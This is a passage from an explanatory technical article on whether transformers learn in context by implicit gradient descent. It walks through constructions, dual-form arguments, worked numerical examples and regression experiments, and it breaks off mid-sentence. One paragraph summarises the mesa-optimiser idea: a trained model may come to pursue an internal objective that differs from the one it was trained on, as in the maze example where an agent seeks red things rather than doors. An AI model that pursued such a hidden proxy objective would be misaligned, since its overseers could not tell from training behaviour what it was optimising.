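# In-context learning in transformers as implicit optimisation: the algorithm, its objective and its biases

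## What is in-context learning, and what would it mean to optimise while reading?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's predictions caused by examples or other data in its prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before, and most large ones use an architecture called the transformer. Since 2022, several research groups have proposed that a transformer fits a small model to the examples in its prompt, roughly as a statistician would fit one to a data set. They propose that it does this by gradient descent, the same method of reducing error step by step that engineers use to train the network.

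*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". Each completed pair is a demonstration, and the unanswered "chien" is the query. A capable language model continues with "dog", even though the prompt doesn't contain the word "translate". If the demonstrations are instead "maison → maisons, chat → chats", the right continuation for the same query is "chiens". The same works with numbers. After "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →" the answer should be 12, and after "1 → 5, 2 → 10, 4 →" it should be 20. The model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

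Demonstrations in the prompt can have a large effect. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on artificial puzzles that its training text was unlikely to contain. One puzzle was to remove stray symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 solved about 8% of cases with only an instruction, 45% with one demonstration, and about 67% with a hundred. Demonstrations did not always help. When the task was to spell a reversed word the right way round, GPT-3 solved less than 1% of cases however many demonstrations it had.

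Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it learned in training, and they thought the balance probably differed from task to task. Translation has to be learned in training, for example, while unscrambling words seems more likely to be learned from the prompt. To test a clearer case, Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on random linear rules instead of text. Each training prompt used a new rule, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Given 40 demonstrations of a new rule, the model answered queries with a normalised squared error of 0.0006. The best-fitting of the 32 million rules from training would have left an error of about 0.2, so looking up an old rule cannot account for the result.

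### What changes while a transformer reads

A transformer works on tokens. In a language model, tokens are pieces of text, on average a little shorter than a word, and in the regression experiments they are numbers from the demonstrations. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the prompt to a prediction.

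Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. By multiplying a token's vector $e_j$ with three weight matrices, it produces a query vector $q_j$, a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. (The query vector exists for every token and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) Attention then compares $q_j$ with the keys of the tokens available to it, and adds up their values in proportion to the match:

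$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i a_{ij}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(k_i^\top q_j\right)$$

Here $P$ is another weight matrix, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that sum to one. A standard layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small network, the multilayer perceptron, to each token separately. Much of the theory concerns a simpler variant, linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw score $k_i^\top q_j$ in place of the share.

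The matrices are the same for every prompt, while the vectors, also called activations, depend on the prompt's contents. Ordinary training, including the later round called fine-tuning, changes the matrices. Whatever a transformer learns from its prompt must be stored in the activations, so it is lost when the prompt is removed.

### Fitting a rule step by step

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. Take the numerical prompt above, with its demonstrations 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$. A common loss is the average squared error, halved for convenience:

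$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient is the slope of the loss as $w$ varies. A gradient step moves $w$ a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, L'(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. At $w = 0$, the loss is 11.25 and the slope is −7.5. With $\eta = 0.2$, one step raises $w$ from 0 to 1.5, which changes the answer to the query "4" from 0 to 6. A second step raises $w$ to 2.25 and the answer to 9, and further steps bring $w$ closer to 3 and the answer closer to 12.

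For a linear model there is also a direct route. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the demonstrations, which a formula delivers without any steps. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. With the inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the answers in a vector $y$, it gives

$$w^* = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

and $\lambda = 0$ brings back least squares. On the two demonstrations above, $\lambda = 1$ yields $w = 2.5$ and an answer of 10. The penalty spoils the fit here, because the demonstrations are exact. When they contain noise, pulling the weights towards zero often improves the prediction for a new input.

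### Where the idea came from

Some of the ingredients are decades older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace them to work of the 1980s on neural networks with two kinds of weights, slow ones that store long-term knowledge and fast ones that vary with the input. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in which a slow network learns by gradient descent to write the weights of a fast one, as a sum of products of vectors. Linear self-attention turns out to have the same form. Without the softmax, and leaving $P$ aside, the quantity that attention computes for token $j$ is

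$$\sum_i v_i \,(k_i^\top q_j) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_j$$

The bracket on the right is a matrix recomputed for each context, and it acts on $q_j$ exactly as a weight matrix would. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues (2016) with an early version of this equivalence. The equivalence removes what looks like the main obstacle to learning with frozen weights, since activations can serve as a weight matrix.

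The idea of two nested loops comes from meta-learning, or learning to learn. In classical meta-learning, an outer procedure tunes an inner one, for instance by choosing its starting weights or learning rate, so that the inner one does well across many tasks. Brown and colleagues applied these terms to language models. They called pretraining on text the outer loop and used "in-context learning" for the inner loop, which runs within a forward pass. Nobody had written an inner procedure for their model, though. It was trained to make good predictions, and whatever procedure it used to make them was encoded in its weights.

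Several groups began almost at once to investigate what that procedure might be. Garg and colleagues showed in August 2022 that their small transformer's error came close to that of least squares, the best possible method for their problem. In November, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer encodes a smaller model in its activations and updates it as demonstrations arrive. This smaller model is called the implicit model, and in the example above it is the single number $w$. Two more papers followed in December. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023, the date of the conference version) stated the hypothesis that later work has mostly tested. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea directly to pretrained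 GPT models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

### The hypothesis and its two objectives

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that transformers trained on auto-regressive tasks, where they predict each item of a sequence from the items before it, learn in context by gradient-based optimisation. In their account, the forward pass constructs an "implicit auto-regressive inner loss" from the data in the prompt, then lowers that loss by following its gradient.

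There are two losses in this story. The training objective is the loss that engineers lower by changing the transformer's weights, written $\theta$. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues it is the squared error of the answer to the query, averaged over a stream of random regression problems $\tau$, each with its own demonstrations $D_\tau$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\, \big\| \hat y_\theta(D_\tau, x_{\tau,\text{query}}) - y_{\tau,\text{query}} \big\|^2$$

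The inner objective is the loss that the forward pass supposedly lowers while $\theta$ stays put. It concerns one prompt only, and the quantity that varies is the implicit model $W$:

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \| W x_i - y_i \|^2$$

The training objective measures squared error on the query, while the inner objective measures squared error on the demonstrations. When the demonstrations are noisy, the $W$ that fits them best is usually not the one that predicts best on a new input, so training will favour a forward pass that stops early or includes something like the ridge penalty. The two objectives differ even more in a language model, where the training objective is usually next-token prediction error over a huge body of text and nobody specifies an inner objective.

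Training can produce a learning algorithm, though this may seem odd at first. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) illustrates this with least squares, which already fits the usual description of an in-context learner because it takes in demonstrations and a query and returns a prediction. The difference is that a statistician derived least squares on paper, while training finds a transformer's procedure by searching over $\theta$.

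AI safety researchers named this possibility before anyone had looked for it in transformers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is an optimiser in this sense ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Its objective may differ from the one used to select it. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training could produce an agent that seeks doors or one that seeks red things, and the training record would be the same in both cases.

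On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers become mesa-optimisers, since they fit a model by gradient descent during the forward pass. Others dispute whether a network with one particular loss built in represents an objective explicitly enough to qualify. The definition was never settled. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger himself called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define".

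### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim, a construction claim, is that some setting of the weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on a loss built from its context. A mathematical proof can settle this. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can take one gradient step on a demonstration using a fixed number of layers and vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Von Oswald and colleagues use only a single layer of linear self-attention.

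The next claim is that training a transformer on regression prompts finds such weights. The proofs cannot establish this. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can also carry out the ridge regression update for a single demonstration, with vectors whose length grows as $d^2$, so the same architecture can implement both methods, and very likely many others. They say that their results concern what a transformer can implement, "though not necessarily learn". Testing the claim requires training a model, and checking its answers may not be enough. In the small example above, gradient descent run for long enough and the least-squares formula both return 12, so the answer to that prompt cannot show which method the model used. This is why von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the ones they had constructed by hand.

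The strongest claim is that language models trained on ordinary text do the same when they read a prompt. Results on regression make this more plausible, but the experiments differ considerably from language modelling. In the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, each token holds an input together with its answer, most of the networks lack the softmax, and every prompt poses a noise-free regression problem. Text rarely comes in that form. A language model has also already learned thousands of tasks, so for "chien →" it may only need to identify the task as translation, without fitting anything new. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process" and present the extension to language models as a hypothesis.

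Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models learn in context by implicit gradient descent. They based this partly on an algebraic resemblance between attention and gradient descent, and partly on experiments in which in-context learning and fine-tuning behaved alike on real tasks. The algebra concerns what attention can compute, while the experiments give evidence about GPT models themselves. But any two procedures that push a model towards the right labels will behave alike in some respects, even if they work differently inside. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questioned the claim within a year, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) returned to the subject a month later.

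## How can attention perform a step of gradient descent?

A gradient step changes a model's weights, while an attention layer changes token vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues connect the two by rewriting the gradient step as a change to the data, with the weights fixed. A prompt with two demonstrations is enough to work through the rewriting numerically.

### From a change of weights to a change of labels

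The inner objective is half the average squared error on the $N$ demonstrations in the context. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds the following matrix to the implicit model's weights $W$:

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(W x_1 - y_1)\,x_1^\top + \dots + (W x_N - y_N)\,x_N^\top\Big]$$

Each demonstration contributes its error, $W x_i - y_i$, multiplied by its input. A demonstration that the model already answers correctly contributes nothing.

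After the step, the error on demonstration $i$ is $(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i$. Because the model is linear, the terms can go into a different order:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x_i - y_i \;=\; W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The left side has the updated weights and the original label $y_i$, while the right side has the original weights and a new label, $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. The two errors are equal for every demonstration, so the loss is equal too. Subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each label therefore has the same effect on the loss as adding $\Delta W$ to the weights. If $W$ starts at zero, the new label is the part of the old label that the updated model does not yet predict.

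The query $x_q$ has no label. Von Oswald and colleagues treat it as one more data point, with an answer entry that starts at $-W x_q$, the negative of the initial prediction. Subtracting $\Delta W x_q$ turns this entry into $-(W + \Delta W)x_q$, and multiplying by −1 at the end gives the updated model's prediction. The procedure doesn't need to store the updated weights.

A forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, is sceptical of much of this research but calls the rewriting "a delicious mathematical trick". The trick suits a transformer because each layer already updates the vectors of its tokens. The post also points out that the trick depends on linearity, because it requires $(W + \Delta W)x$ to split into $Wx + \Delta W x$. The output of a non-linear model does not split like that.

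### The matrices

In the construction each token stacks an input on top of its label, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. Linear self-attention adds $P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j)$ to every token, and the task is to choose the matrices so that this sum equals the change of labels above. Von Oswald and colleagues choose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

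where $I$ is the identity matrix and $W_0$ holds the starting weights of the implicit model. The key and query matrices keep a token's input and erase its label, so the match score between two tokens is $x_i^\top x_j$, the inner product of their inputs. The value matrix computes the error $W_0 x_i - y_i$ and places it in the label's position. $P$ supplies the learning rate. Together they leave the input $x_j$ as it was and turn the label $y_j$ into

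$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^\top x_j)\,(W_0 x_i - y_i) \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

which is the new label that a gradient step produces. The layer does the same arithmetic as gradient descent in a different order. Gradient descent first sums the errors times the inputs to get $\Delta W$ and then applies $\Delta W$ to $x_j$. Attention first compares $x_j$ with each demonstration's input and then adds up the errors in proportion.

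The sum runs over the demonstrations only, so the query token receives an update but does not contribute to any other token's. This differs slightly from ordinary attention, but the difference has no effect in the first layer if $W_0 = 0$, because the query's answer entry, and therefore its value vector, is then zero.

$\eta$ and $N$ are both built into $P$, so they are the same for every prompt. Training can tune the step size to suit the average task, but the layer cannot adjust the learning rate for each prompt. If the context is twice as long, the same matrices produce a step twice as large.

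The individual matrices are not unique, because only the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output. Doubling the first product and halving the second also leaves the output unchanged. Apart from such rescaling, the products must have this form, or the linear attention layer computes a different sum.

### A worked example

Take the context (1, 2), (2, 4), where the second number is always twice the first, and the query 3. The starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.2. At the start the errors are −2 and −4, and the gradient is

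$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[(-2)\cdot 1 + (-4)\cdot 2\big] = -5$$

The step raises the weight by 0.2 × 5, from 0 to 1. The updated model predicts 3 for the query.

The attention layer starts from the tokens (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). The keys are 1 and 2 and the query vector is 3, so the match scores are 3 and 6. The values are the errors, −2 and −4, and $P$ is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The layer adds

$$0.1 \times \big[(-2)\cdot 3 + (-4)\cdot 6\big] = -3$$

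to the query's answer entry, which goes from 0 to −3. Flipping the sign gives 3, the same as before. The weight 1 never appeared in the calculation.

With a learning rate of 0.4, the step reaches the exact weight, 2, and the prediction is 6. One step is enough because the model has only one weight. The slope of its loss changes by (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5 per unit of weight, so a learning rate of 1/2.5 = 0.4 reaches the minimum. With several inputs, this rate of change usually differs between directions, and no single learning rate reaches the minimum in one step. Even with one weight, the right learning rate depends on the context. If the demonstrations were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, a layer built for a learning rate of 0.4 would raise the weight from 0 to 8, far past the correct value of 2.

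### Several layers, several steps

The layer also updates the demonstrations themselves. With learning rate 0.2, their labels drop from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. These are the labels that the next layer sees, and it can repeat the procedure with the same matrices:

| After layer | Labels of the demonstrations | Query's answer entry | Prediction | Weight of the implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
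| 1 | 1, 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The last column shows the result of ordinary gradient descent on the original data. The two agree because the second layer's value matrix, applied to the new labels, computes $W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$. This equals $(W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i$, the error of the updated model on the original label. A stack of $K$ layers therefore takes $K$ gradient steps, and each layer can have its own learning rate. From the second layer on, the query's answer entry is no longer zero, so the sum must exclude the query.

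All of this leaves out the softmax, which nearly every large language model uses. Softmax shares are always positive, while gradient descent needs weights that can be negative. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest getting round this with two heads. When the scores are small, the exponential inside the softmax is close to one plus the score, so each share is roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the score. A second head with the signs of its scores reversed has the same constant, so subtracting one head from the other removes it. But because each head's shares sum to one, the difference depends on how far each score is from the average. The result is close to linear attention only if the scores average about zero, as they tend to when the inputs are spread evenly around zero.

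*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* also argues that the single-layer result is less surprising than it sounds. One gradient step on a linear model from a fixed start gives a prediction that is linear in the query, and a layer of linear attention can represent many such functions. On this view, it is "almost a given" that some setting of the weights implements the step, and the interesting question is whether training finds it. That seems right about the query, but the prediction must also depend on the demonstrations in the right way. This requires products of errors and inputs, which attention supplies.

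### Rules that are not linear

A linear model cannot fit most of what people put into prompts. For example, the demonstrations 1 → 1 and 2 → 4 follow the rule y = x², but the best single weight for them is 1.8, which gives 5.4 for the query 3 instead of 9.

The multilayer perceptron can help here. Suppose that it comes before the attention layer and replaces each input $x$ with a vector of features $m(x)$, leaving the label alone. The attention layer then takes its gradient step on

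$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \| W m(x_i) - y_i \|^2$$

If $m(x) = x^2$, the demonstrations become 1 → 1 and 4 → 4, which a weight of 1 fits exactly. The query's feature is 9, so the model can answer correctly. The implicit model is still linear, but in $m(x)$ rather than $x$.

Starting from $W_0 = 0$, one step gives the prediction

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\; m(x_i)^\top m(x_q)$$

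The features enter only through the inner product $k(x_i, x_q) = m(x_i)^\top m(x_q)$, a kernel that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction is a sum of the demonstrated labels, with more weight on those whose inputs are similar to the query. Fitting a linear map on the features by squared error through this kernel is called kernel regression, and a single layer takes one step towards that fit. With one layer, this is hard to distinguish from kernel smoothing, a simpler method that only takes weighted sums of the given labels. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the gradient view becomes more useful with depth, because later layers work on labels that earlier layers have corrected.

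To take several steps on one fixed set of features, a transformer needs the perceptrons after the first block to leave those features unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues mention this as one possible arrangement and leave open what the perceptrons between steps do in deep transformers.

Training fixes the features, and the context determines only how they are combined. If no linear combination of these features comes close to the demonstrated rule, more demonstrations or gradient steps will not produce one, because the construction does not backpropagate into $m$.

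### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

So far every token has held both an input and its label. In a language model they would normally be in separate tokens, and the construction then fails, because attention builds the key and the value for position $i$ from the same token. It can therefore multiply an error by an input only if that token contains both.

An earlier attention layer can put them together. Give each token a code for its position in the sequence, for instance a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Von Oswald and colleagues choose a query matrix that turns a token's position code into the code of the next position, and a key matrix that returns the token's own code. Each token then matches the one that follows it and no other. The value matrix passes on the label stored there, which goes into the space that the position code occupied. An input token $x_i$ followed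 by a label token $y_i$ becomes a combined token $(x_i, y_i)$, and the next layer can perform the gradient step. (In GPT-style models, tokens cannot see what comes after them, so the copy would have to run the other way, from the input to the label.)

To test whether something like this happens in practice, von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention network on prompts with alternating input and label tokens. The trained network's loss matched that of one step of gradient descent rather than two, which is consistent with the first layer being used for copying. They also measured how strongly the first layer's output at each position depended on the input tokens. Shortly before the loss fell to the level of gradient descent, the output became sensitive to the neighbouring token but not to the others.

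This is decent evidence for a division of labour between layers, though sensitivity to a neighbouring token doesn't prove that the layer copies a label into a dedicated slot. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens and varied a lot between random starting points. It failed completely with linear attention in the first layer, so von Oswald and colleagues put the softmax back there. They call the findings preliminary.

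Copying makes the construction less artificial, but it isn't enough for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France? Paris". The transformer must also find the question and the answer, each several tokens long, and turn them into vectors that a linear map can relate. The forum post describes this translation as the most interesting part of the problem, but the construction assumes it has already been done.

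### Attention as a weight update, whatever the weights

Some results in this literature look much more general, because they hold for every setting of the weights. Dai and colleagues start from an ordinary linear layer trained by gradient descent. Training adds to its starting matrix $W_0$ a sum of products $\sum_i \epsilon_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is a past input and $\epsilon_i$ is the error signal for the corresponding output, already multiplied by minus the learning rate. Applied to a new input $x$, the trained layer gives

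$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i \epsilon_i x_i^\top\Big)x \;=\; W_0 x + \sum_i \epsilon_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values and the past inputs as keys. This is the dual form of a trained linear layer.

Dai and colleagues then read the equation backwards. They take an attention head in a GPT model, drop the softmax and the scaling factor, and split its sum into the tokens of the demonstrations and the tokens of the query's own text:

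$$\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{query text}} v_i k_i^\top}_{W_{\text{zero-shot}}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} v_i k_i^\top\Big)}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\, q$$

The first matrix gives the head's output when there are no demonstrations, and the second looks like an update that the demonstrations make to the first. Dai and colleagues call the values $v_i$ of the demonstration tokens "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals. They conclude that the model produces gradients during its forward pass and applies them to itself through attention.

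The split is less clean in a real model than in theory. With softmax, adding demonstrations reduces the attention weights on the query's own tokens, so the first term changes as well. Beyond the first layer, the vectors of the query's tokens already contain information from the demonstrations, so the first matrix differs from the one the model would have without them.

The larger difficulty is in reading the equivalence backwards, from attention to gradient descent. In the trained linear layer, $\epsilon_i$ is an error signal because it comes from differentiating a chosen loss. In the attention head, $v_i$ is the value matrix applied to the token, and the derivation doesn't specify a loss whose gradient would be $v_i$.

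Suppose the worked example keeps its learning rate of 0.2 but the block $-I$ in the value matrix changes sign. The values are now 2 and 4 instead of −2 and −4, the query's answer entry becomes 3, and the prediction is −3. The implicit model's weight moves from 0 to −1, away from the correct value of 2, and the loss on the demonstrations rises from 5 to 11.25, whereas with the original matrices it falls to 1.25. The formula for $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ describes both layers equally well, because both have values, keys and an update that is a sum of products, but only the original layer moves the weight towards the correct value.

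### A context as a change to the next layer's weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) obtain a similar identity without removing the softmax. They show that in a transformer block (an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron), adding a context has the same effect on the output as changing the perceptron's first weight matrix.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Call that matrix $U$. For a given query token, let $f$ be the vector that the perceptron receives when there is no context, and $g$ the vector it receives when there is one. With the context, the perceptron begins by computing $Ug$. The aim is to find a change $\Delta U$ that produces the same result from $f$:

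$$(U + \Delta U)\,f = U g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Delta U\, f = U(g - f)$$

Provided that $f$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta U = \frac{U(g - f)\, f^\top}{\|f\|^2}$$

because $f^\top f = \|f\|^2$, and multiplying by $f$ leaves exactly $U(g-f)$. Everything after $U$ in the perceptron then receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same.

The matrix $\Delta U$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. Adding any matrix $Z$ with $Zf = 0$ gives another solution to the equation. Dherin and colleagues single out $\Delta U$ because it has the smallest sum of squared entries of any solution. Treated as long vectors, $\Delta U$ and any such $Z$ are at right angles, so adding $Z$ can only increase this sum. $\Delta U$ also leaves the perceptron's response unchanged for every input at right angles to $f$.

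For example, suppose a perceptron unit has weights $U = (3, 1)$. Without the context, it receives $f = (1, 0)$ and computes 3. With the context, it receives $g = (1, 2)$ and computes 5. The formula gives $\Delta U = (2, 0)$, and the new weights $(5, 1)$ applied to the original input $(1, 0)$ also give 5.

In real transformer blocks, skip connections carry the attention layer's output past the perceptron as well as through it. Changing $U$ cannot affect the part that bypasses the perceptron, so the full version of the theorem also changes the bias, a constant vector that the perceptron adds at the end. Dherin and colleagues checked this version on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The blocks' outputs with the context matched their outputs with changed weights and no context to about one part in a million.

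*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original theorem from the last token and the first block to every token position and every block. It also covers layer normalisation, a rescaling step, in the position where most current language models have it. The derivation above follows the paper's general form, in which $f$ and $g$ can be any two inputs to the perceptron. In this form, the result does not depend on how attention works. Dherin and colleagues likewise note that their theorem also holds if a recurrent network, an older kind of sequence model, replaces the attention layer.

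The change $\Delta U$ is "implicit" in a stronger sense than in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, where the activations hold the remaining errors and one could read them off layer by layer. Dherin and colleagues state that the transformer never computes $\Delta U$. The change is part of a different calculation that would have given the same output.

$\Delta U$ also depends on the query, whereas the weights of a trained model do not. In the small example, the new weights $(5, 1)$ would respond to a second query with $f = (0, 1)$ exactly as the old ones did, so capturing the context's effect on that query would require another update. In the linear construction of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, a single $\Delta W$ serves every query. To remove the dependence on the query, Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed update to the effects of a context on up to 100 sample queries.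 In a one-block transformer trained on linear regression, the fixed update reproduced the effect on new queries more closely as the number of samples grew. However, they expect that no single update is exact for a general block.

### Which loss does each update reduce?

In the construction, the loss is the squared error on the demonstrations, because the value matrix computes its error terms. Dai and colleagues' derivation does not specify a loss. Dherin and colleagues specify one, but it is unusual.

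They add the context one token at a time and compute the matrix $U_i$ that stands in for the first $i$ tokens. The sequence $U_0, U_1, U_2, \dots$ then looks like the path of a model in training. If $G_i = U_{i+1} - U_i$ is the change that the next token brings, each change is a gradient step with learning rate $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(U) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top U)$$

Here the trace adds up the products of matching entries of $G_i$ and $U$. The loss is linear in $U$, so it can fall without limit and the process can never reach a minimum. The loss also changes with every token, and each one is defined by the step it is meant to explain.

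Any sequence can be described as gradient descent in this way. Suppose a number starts at 0, then arbitrarily goes up by 3 and down by 7. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-3w$ and the second is a gradient step on the loss $7w$. Dherin and colleagues concede that the gradient form is just algebra. They say the substance of their result is that each step measures how much the next token changes the attention layer's output.

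With linear attention, a perceptron reduced to a single linear layer, and suitable keys, queries and values, the accumulated update becomes one gradient step on the squared error over the demonstrations. Like the similar construction of von Oswald and colleagues, this requires particular weights to recover a proper task loss. The identity itself, however, holds for any weights and any prompt, including an untrained network and a prompt without examples.

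The formula also applies to an untrained network. Its weights are random, but its output still depends on its context, so $g$ differs from $f$ and $\Delta U$ is non-zero. One can still write the sequence of updates as gradient descent, but the network's answers don't improve as demonstrations arrive, except by luck. The identity holds whether or not a network learns from its prompt, so it is not evidence that the network does. Such evidence requires a loss defined without reference to the update, such as the error on the demonstrations or on new queries, and a check that the update reduces it.

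Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned the perceptron weights of a trained regression transformer on the same demonstrations that they placed in its context, and compared the real updates with the implicit ones. Both lowered the test error at a similar pace, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. The algebraic identity does not guarantee this similarity, so the result is some evidence about the trained network, at least on regression prompts. Without the same comparison on an untrained network, it is harder to judge how much of the alignment is due to training. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* ran that control for Dai and colleagues' measurements on language models, and the untrained models scored about as high as the trained ones on one of the main similarity measures.

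## Which algorithm do small transformers learn when trained on regression?

To identify the algorithm a trained transformer uses, researchers need a problem for which they can compute each candidate algorithm's predictions. Most use the regression set-up of Garg and colleagues, in which each prompt has a new random weight vector $w$ and answers $y_i = w^\top x_i$, sometimes with added noise.

The experiments differ in where they apply the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues measure the error on the final query only. Garg and colleagues, like Akyürek and colleagues, have the model predict every answer in the prompt from the pairs before it, so the same weights must work with one demonstration or forty. The models range from a single layer of linear attention to a complete transformer with 16 layers, and the algorithm learned depends heavily on the model used.

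### One layer of linear attention

Von Oswald and colleagues started with the model their construction describes, a single layer of linear self-attention with one head. Each prompt contained 10 noiseless demonstrations, each with 10 input values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Ten exact demonstrations determine the ten coefficients, so least squares would answer every query correctly. A single gradient step leaves a large error, so the two methods are easy to tell apart.

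For comparison, they ran one step of gradient descent from zero, with the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer had the same average loss as gradient descent and gave nearly the same predictions. They also compared sensitivities, which measure how much a prediction changes when one of the query's inputs changes. Because the layer's prediction is linear in the query, its sensitivities are the weights of its implicit model. The cosine similarity between these weights and those of gradient descent was very close to 1, meaning that the two weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

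They then compared the layer's trained weights with the hand-built ones. Once they corrected for the free scale factor, the two sets of matrices looked the same, and a layer using their average had the same loss as either. Averaging the weights of two networks that solve a problem in unrelated ways usually gives a poor network.

The trained layer also failed in the same cases as gradient descent. When the inputs cover a wider range, as in the worked example with doubled inputs, the old learning rate is too large and the error of gradient descent rises quickly. The trained layer's error rose by the same amount. Least squares has no learning rate, so it would not have had this problem. The layer was also applied 50 times in a row, although it had been trained with only one application. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged with full-size updates. When each update was scaled down to three-quarters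 of its size, both reduced the loss steadily and at the same rate.

These results are among the clearest in the field, as long as training covers a few thousand different tasks. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds a similar match for a regression problem with two groups of inputs, where the trained layer behaves almost identically to the constructed gradient step on new tasks. But a single layer of linear attention can represent few other procedures, so the match may come more from the architecture than from any tendency of training to discover gradient descent.

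### Why one layer ends up with a gradient step

Three groups worked out in 2023 what the best possible weights for such a layer are. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that the inputs and the true weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers and that the answers contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They first rewrite the training loss as

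$$\text{loss} = C + \mathbb{E}\,\big\| w_{\text{layer}} - w_{\text{ridge}} \big\|^2$$

where $C$ is a constant, $w_{\text{layer}}$ is the weight vector that the layer in effect applies to the query, and $w_{\text{ridge}}$ is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\sigma^2$. Under these assumptions, ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected error given how the tasks arise. So training pulls the layer towards ridge regression, but the layer cannot get there. Ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs, while a linear attention layer can only multiply entries of its tokens together and add up the products.

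The closest it can come is a multiple of $X^\top y = \sum_i y_i x_i$, which is also what one gradient step from zero produces. The best multiple is

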